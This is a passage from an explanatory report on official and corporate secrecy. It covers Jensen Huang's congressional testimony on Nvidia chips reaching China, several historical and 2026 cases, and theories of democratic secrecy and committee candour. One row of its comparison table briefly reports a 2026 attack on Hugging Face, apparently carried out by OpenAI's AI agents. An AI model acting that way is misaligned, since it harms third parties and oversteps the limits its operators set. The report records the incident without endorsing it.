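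The public setting may not have caused these admissions. By then Huang knew which answers had angered the House members, and Teter had testified in between. Questioning Huang in private first helped the senators prepare, but it also let him rehearse.

The public, however, could watch Huang answer questions about his earlier statements, and investors who had relied on them could judge his response. Warren reminded him of a November 2025 interview in which he had said that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. Huang said the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that when she asked whether his statements about Megaspeed had been true, he did not give a plain yes or no but answered, "I made statements that were truthful." A Justice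 Department official told Newsweek that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

### What the private questioning protected

The House Intelligence Committee had been due to join the December 1 interview, but its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, pulled out the day before. He said he would be deeply concerned if a member hinted at classified knowledge in an unclassified setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang to avoid intelligence committee scrutiny in hearing*. This is a serious concern because a question can reveal a secret even if the witness refuses to answer. If a member asked about a particular meeting in Shanghai, for example, Huang might learn that an intelligence agency had been watching it.

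But the decision excluded members who had heard from the spy agencies. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that those members were well placed to ask how the chips had reached China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, accused Republicans of trying to bury the scandal. The classified hearing on December 10 should let the committee ask its questions safely, though the public may never learn the answers. Himes had already met Huang alone for about 45 minutes, which Crawford's spokesperson called "inappropriate", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear for classified hearing with House Intelligence Committee*.

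In an investigation, private interviews can stop one witness from adjusting his story to match another's. This protection was weak here, because Huang's staff and lawyers heard his whole interview and members described it to reporters the night before Teter testified.

The record is too thin to show whether the redactions cover confidential business information, personal details or something else. Huang said he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much it had earned from them, so he did not supply the most obviously sensitive figures.

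Huang's privacy lasted only a few hours before the chairmen published a list of highlights, with his denial of other recent affairs in second place. His relationship with Alice Huang was relevant to national security, and other affairs might have been too if they exposed him to blackmail or he had to report them to keep a clearance. But the committees could have examined this without publicizing it. OpenAI arguably protected Altman's reputation better by sending Kwon to a public hearing in his place.

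The Senate Banking Committee will privately question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approved Nvidia's chip sales to China, on December 17. WSVN's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*, an Associated Press report, notes that the White House had to approve his appearance. Privacy may have been a condition, but neither side is known to have confirmed this. The committee will have questioned Nvidia's chief executive in public but the official responsible for export policy in private. Meeks, who is due to lead the House Foreign Affairs Committee from January, has promised public hearings with administration witnesses, including Lutnick.

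## What the cases share and what research says about closed doors

The eight cases span more than 80 years. Governments kept the secrets in some cases, companies in others, and two congressional committees in one.

| Case | What was secret | Who imposed the secrecy | Who learned of it | Who could not speak | Record | How the facts came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | The weapon and its cost | The president and the Army | Seven legislators, later a few more | Project staff; the legislators, by agreement | Diaries and memos | Official report in August 1945, after Hiroshima |
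| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Laboratory methods; an intelligence assessment | Journals, at the government's request; intelligence agencies | An expert board; for the papers, also a WHO meeting | Board members, about the assessment | Written findings | Full papers in May and June 2012; the gist of the assessment at a Senate hearing |
| Senate AI briefings, 2023 | Talks at nine forums; one classified briefing | The senators who hosted; the executive branch | Senators, staff and, at the forums, invited speakers | Senators, about the classified briefing | Written statements from the forums, no transcript | Forum speakers talked to reporters; the briefing is still secret |
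| Testing framework, 2026 | Rules for testing models; names of trusted partners | The White House | A group of AI companies | The government's testing centre, about its results | 30 documents, 60 pages | Leaks and a court-case index; text still secret in November |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, to 2024 | The contract terms | OpenAI | Departing employees | Everyone who signed | Contracts and emails | Press reports in May 2024 |
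| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | OpenAI's internal records | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, in part | OpenAI's employees | Records of the agents' work | The victim's disclosure in July; three reports in August |
| Medicare breach, 2026 | The breach itself | OpenAI, then briefly the Australian government | Australian officials, from September | Nobody, as far as is known | Company logs; government emails | The prime minister in September; the emails in November |
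| Huang interview, 2026 | His sworn answers, for three days | Two House committees | Four members, with staff and lawyers | Nobody, apparently | 253-page transcript, redacted | Members' remarks that night; transcript on December 4 |

Technical facts often came out sooner than officials' reasons. The Army published much of the physics behind the bomb within a week of Hiroshima, and the flu papers appeared in full about six months after the board first advised against publishing them that way. But the intelligence assessment that helped change the board's mind and the seven-page testing framework are still secret. If danger alone decided what stayed secret, one would expect the opposite. A likely explanation is that scientists want to publish their work and rivals can repeat it, whereas outsiders can't independently find out why an official made a decision. The engineering of the bomb is an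 exception, since it stayed secret much longer than the physics.

Most disclosures happened because the people keeping the secret chose to make them or because an event made silence pointless. Outsiders rarely forced disclosure, though lawyers did in Musk's suit against OpenAI, and an Australian senator obtained the government's emails about the Medicare breach. By November 2026 the freedom-of-information suit over the testing framework had produced only a list of what the government was withholding.

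The tightest restrictions usually fell on people with little power, such as project staff and departing employees, while legislators were freer to talk. The House members who questioned Huang told reporters within hours what he had said, and readers could check their accounts against the transcript once it came out. Readers can't check accounts of Schumer's forums this way because the forums left no transcript.

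In both 1944 and 2026, companies that the government needed knew more than most of Congress. The Army could not build the bomb without industrial contractors, and the White House cannot test a model unless the developer hands it over. Legislators had a constitutional claim to the information, but the executive branch urgently wanted something from them only in 1944, when it needed money and finally briefed a few of them.

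### Thompson's problem: judging a policy that has to stay secret

Some policies that voters would support stop working once everyone knows the details. Unmarked police cars, for example, are much less useful if the city publishes their number plates. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the resulting problem in a 1999 article, "Democratic Secrecy". Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but they cannot judge a policy whose success depends on their not knowing about it. Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, quotes Thompson's view that this conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Democracy requires both accountability and a government that can carry out what the voters want.

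One possible answer is to ask whether a policy would survive being made public, without publishing it. This resembles a test proposed by the philosopher Immanuel Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kant's test applies to the principle behind an action rather than the action itself, so it can allow actual secrecy. Thompson objected that officials start from assumptions too disputed to settle by imagining what citizens would say. An official who is sure he is right will nearly always conclude that the public would agree.

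Thompson's answer is that citizens can judge the rules for keeping secrets even when they can't see the secrets. He calls this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. In a book with Amy Gutmann, he turned the idea into conditions. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details after officials have carried it out. Sagar notes that under these conditions, a government would need public approval to have secret prisons but would not have to say where they were.

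*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* distinguishes this argument from another of Thompson's, that secrecy is justified when it is necessary. Necessity is the more familiar defence, but it may not be enough. A 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog argues that governments claiming emergency powers of secrecy must appeal to principles that permit them to override the normal limits. It adds that secrecy shuts citizens out of making the policies they have to obey, which is a harm even if the policies turn out well. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska, in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, also denies that necessity alone can make executive secrecy legitimate.

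In *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), Mokrosinska argues that democratic governments may keep secrets, even though they have no right to privacy like a person's. She derives this permission from their authority to make binding decisions, which citizens accept even when they dislike a particular decision. A person's private matters are nobody else's business, but officials must answer for what they keep secret.

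Thompson's answer applies well to the testing framework. The test tasks are first-order secrets that most people would probably agree to hide. The framework contains the rules for running the process, which Thompson thinks citizens should be able to judge. The June order went some way towards this by announcing that the benchmarking would be classified and describing the main steps. But the White House will not publish the rules themselves, so outsiders cannot judge them.

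Woods (2018) argues in *The Transparency Tax* that governments can make a law's obligations fully public with little downside, which is a practical reason to publish them. The White House could reply that a voluntary framework creates no obligations. That reply would be more convincing if the administration had not already made Anthropic suspend access to a model.

### Pozen's deep and shallow secrets

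Thompson's solution works only if citizens know there is a secret. In *Deep Secrecy*, the law professor David Pozen (2010) distinguishes government secrets mainly by whether outsiders know they exist. A secret is shallow if ordinary people know officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so nobody else can ask about it.

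Pozen took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had used it for private dealings such as contracts. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her performance, what he said there is a shallow secret. If she doesn't know that he held a meeting, it is a deep one. Government secrets are messier because many different people may know different parts, so Pozen places them on a scale, using four measures:

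- how many people know that a secret exists
- what sorts of people know
- how much they know
- how soon they know

The variety of people who know a secret can matter more than their number. Pozen imagines a secret plan by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to assassinate a foreign leader. Telling more CIA officers might change little, since they have similar training and loyalties, but telling a few Justice Department lawyers could stop the plan, because their job is to enforce the law. Timing also matters, since people who learn of the plan after the killing can't prevent it.

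Most of the usual remedies also fail against deep secrets. A freedom-of-information request has to describe the records sought, and a plaintiff has to know what to complain about. Pozen warns that such remedies may even encourage officials to hide a programme's existence, since nobody requests records of a programme they don't suspect exists.

He uses the atomic bomb to show how hard it can be to tell a shallow secret from a deep one. Everyone knew in wartime that the government was developing weapons, so the project was a shallow secret when described in those general terms, but a deep one when described more precisely as a nuclear weapon, which hardly anyone expected.

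Pozen's four measures help explain what happened in Congress. By early 1945 the secret was shallow for Congressman Albert Engel, because constituents' rumours had told him that something was being hidden, although he had no idea what the plants made. He could therefore threaten an investigation, which a member who had heard nothing could not do. But the threat did not get him told about the bomb in time to discuss whether to use it, and by Pozen's fourth measure that was the disclosure that mattered most.

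Shallow secrets can therefore still be serious. Jenny-Brooke Condon, another law professor, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct. The public may know that a programme exists but be unable to find out whether officials are breaking the law. Pozen accepts that some shallow secrets are highly objectionable because of what they hide. A secret's depth helps to predict whether anyone will challenge it, but is much less useful for predicting whether the challenge will succeed.

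### Sagar's doubts about legislators, courts and leakers

Pozen wants to make deep secrets shallower by telling more kinds of officials about them. Sagar, a political theorist, doubts that citizens have good reason to trust those officials. He argues that somebody has to decide which secrets are justified, and that this person or body must see the secrets and so work in private. Citizens who feared that the executive would abuse secrecy then have to fear that its overseer will do the same.

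Legislators depend on the executive for information, and an administration may tell its critics least. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the warrantless surveillance programme from the press. Sagar thinks oversight by a secret committee would be flawed even with full access. An open committee is useful partly because a single member can alert the public. A secret committee cannot allow this, so its majority decides what to disclose. A majority from the president's party may protect him, while one from the other party may release whatever embarrasses him.

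Judges tend to defer to the government's claims that disclosure would do harm. In a 2003 freedom-of-information case that Sagar cites, a federal appeals court called it "unwise to undertake searching judicial review" of such claims. Later disclosure is also only a partial solution, because officials can always say the danger has not passed, and a new administration may release only what hurts its predecessor.

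This leaves leaks, which work because they do not require the executive's cooperation. Sagar objects to relying on them because a government cannot legalise leaking without legalising disobedience among its own staff, nobody elected the leaker or the reporter, and readers can't check an anonymous source who claims to have seen secret evidence. He cites the *New York Times* reporter Judith Miller, whose anonymous sources helped make the case for war by describing Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Other journalists later exposed the flaws in her work, so Sagar suggests that competition between news organisations may provide some protection.

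The bird flu case illustrates his worry. The public learned from Michael Osterholm's leaked letter and the official reply that the two sides disagreed about the classified briefing, but had no way to check who was right. Readers had to decide whether to believe the insider or the official.

But Sagar holds oversight to a high standard. Some arrangements are better than others, even though he shows that no overseer can give citizens complete confidence. Legislators, judges and reporters have different motives and make different mistakes, so hiding misconduct from all of them is harder than hiding it from one. In the flu case, the leak and an open Senate hearing together revealed far more about the briefing than the board's written findings did.

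### Does privacy make people more candid?

A group of prominent writers, including David Frum and Francis Fukuyama, partly blame excessive openness for the failings of American government, according to the Washington think tank Brookings (2016). They worry, among other things, that people speak less honestly or refuse to compromise when outsiders are listening. Schumer gave a similar reason for closing his AI forums.

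Some of the best evidence on candour comes from an accident at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee has up to 19 members, 12 of whom vote, and normally meets eight times a year to set interest rates. Staff recorded the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, members learned that there were typed transcripts going back to 1976. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish them, and to publish future transcripts after about five years.

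Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew outsiders would eventually read the record. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication might reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modeled committee members who care about their reputations. A member who contradicts the chairman in public and turns out to be wrong looks incompetent, so agreeing is safer. In private, fewer people see the mistake. The committee had always published its votes, so to test the model the researchers looked for a change in what members said, not only in how they voted. They coded deliberations from 1989 to 1997 for spoken disagreement with the chairman's proposals and found that members were less likely to voice dissent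 after 1993.

A before-and-after comparison has a weakness, because other things changed at about the same time. In February 1994 the committee began announcing its decisions immediately and started a series of rate increases. Members might have had less to disagree about.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat tried to separate the effect of publication from that of other changes in a 2018 study of the 149 meetings held under Greenspan between 1987 and 2006. They used software to sort the words in the transcripts into dozens of topics, then compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. Newer members have more to prove, so publication should affect them more. A change in the economy that affected everyone equally would not produce this difference.

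Hansen and colleagues found two effects, which they call discipline and conformity. When discussing the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and referred to more data, which suggests that they prepared better. When discussing what the committee should do, they joined in less and asked fewer questions. The researchers then measured influence by whether other members took up the topics a speaker had raised. By this measure, newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss of free discussion.

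Greenspan was therefore partly right. Publication made people more cautious, but it also made them work harder. The influence measure does not show whether the committee set better interest rates, which would be much harder to establish. Outsiders have also learned about disagreements within the committee from the transcripts. The committee's statements typically sounded unanimous, but the economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko describes historical transcripts in which members held systematically different beliefs about how interest rates affect the economy.

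These results do not show what happens when a committee opens its meetings to the public, because the Federal Reserve's meetings stayed closed and members knew that nobody outside would read their words for about five years. A live hearing puts much more pressure on speakers. Officials can also respond to publication by settling the difficult points beforehand, in informal conversations that nobody transcribes.

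### Open and closed bargaining

David Stasavage also modelled open-door and closed-door negotiations in a 2004 article. In the model, two representatives negotiate for two groups of voters, who don't know whether their representatives share their interests. If the voters can watch, each representative has a reason to make extreme demands, because refusing to compromise looks like loyalty. The talks may then fail even though both groups would have accepted a deal. Behind closed doors, representatives can't impress voters this way, so a deal is easier. But a representative who doesn't share the voters' interests can also give away more without the voters noticing.

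The Independent Institute, in a review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government*, adds that open debate makes it risky for a senator to admit a mistake, since voters tend to dislike politicians who change their position. This is a good argument for letting senators negotiate a bill in private, as long as they publish the text in time for others to object. It is a weaker argument for closing the AI forums, where senators mostly listened to executives and advocates.

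Privacy is probably less useful with company witnesses than with central bankers. Federal Reserve officials share a legal duty to keep prices stable and employment high, and their colleagues can usually spot a bad argument. Their main temptation is to protect their reputations by agreeing with the chairman, and privacy reduces it. An executive wants favourable rules, government contracts and a high share price. Those motives are just as strong in a senator's office as at a hearing, and the senator may not know enough to notice what the executive leaves out. Privacy also excludes the competitors, former employees and journalists who might correct him.

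An executive may still reveal more in private, such as an unrepaired security flaw or a plan that rivals would copy. The best reason for a closed session is then to get that information, and a committee can ask for it without assuming that he will be franker about everything else. Former employees are different, since a witness who fears retaliation may well speak more freely in private.

### Remedies between full secrecy and full openness

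Pozen suggests that officials start with the widest audience they can safely tell. If they cannot tell the public about a plan in advance, they should tell Congress. If they cannot tell Congress, they should consult other agencies or, failing that, more people within their own agency. Several arrangements could put this into practice, each dealing with a different harm.

Public summaries help when citizens do not know enough about a secret to ask questions. Congress can require officials to publish the types of action they have taken, their reasons and the legal authority they relied on, while leaving out names and technical details. Pozen also mentions Sweden, where agencies list their documents in an official register even if they withhold the contents. But the officials who keep the secret also write the summary, and they can leave out what mattered most.

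Officials often object that even a summary will lead to demands for more. William Colby, a former CIA director, told Congress that publishing the total intelligence budget would soon force the agencies to discuss their activities in detail. The government was still refusing to release the total when Sagar wrote in 2007, but later that year Congress required it to publish the figure. Colby's fear was reasonable, but officials have since published the total every year while keeping most of the breakdown secret.

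**Delayed transcripts** eventually expose participants who give a false account of a meeting. They preserve arguments that a summary might play down. Their main drawback is that they arrive too late to influence the decision. A five-year delay may be acceptable for interest-rate decisions, but an AI model could be obsolete long before then, so a few months would often be more useful. Someone other than the participants should control the release date, because an official who can extend the delay will be tempted to do so when the transcript is embarrassing. Witnesses need to know the date before they speak, which those in the Oppenheimer hearing did not.

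Independent experts with security clearances would help legislators in the position of Senator Jay Rockefeller, who could not evaluate a secret surveillance programme alone. Pozen thinks the simplest and most important reform to the most restricted briefings would be to let cleared congressional staff attend. But the executive branch grants clearances and can delay them, as Oppenheimer's lawyer discovered. Many of the people who understand AI best also work for AI companies or hold shares in them. And a clearance is not much use without access to the underlying evidence, as the flu board found.

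An inspector general can find misconduct that no outsider suspects, because he works inside the agency and employees can come to him. Pozen considers such offices better at investigating past decisions than at influencing current ones. They also belong to the executive branch, so a president may be able to remove an inspector general or stop a complaint from reaching Congress. Their authority generally covers government programmes and contracts, not everything a private company does. Anthropic's agreement to give METR's staff access like that of its own employees is a rough private equivalent, but METR has no legal power to demand what the company leaves out.

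A committee can also pair a closed session with an open one, so that it doesn't have to withhold a whole subject from the public to protect a few real secrets. It could question a company openly about who approved a release and when managers learned of a failed test, then discuss in private how someone might exploit the flaw. A witness might try to postpone every awkward question until the closed session. To discourage this, the chair could ask him to state publicly why each answer must be secret, and the committee could later report which questions he had answered. The committee should usually hold the open session first. Otherwise the witness can learn in private what the members know and prepare his public answers accordingly, as Huang had the chance to do.
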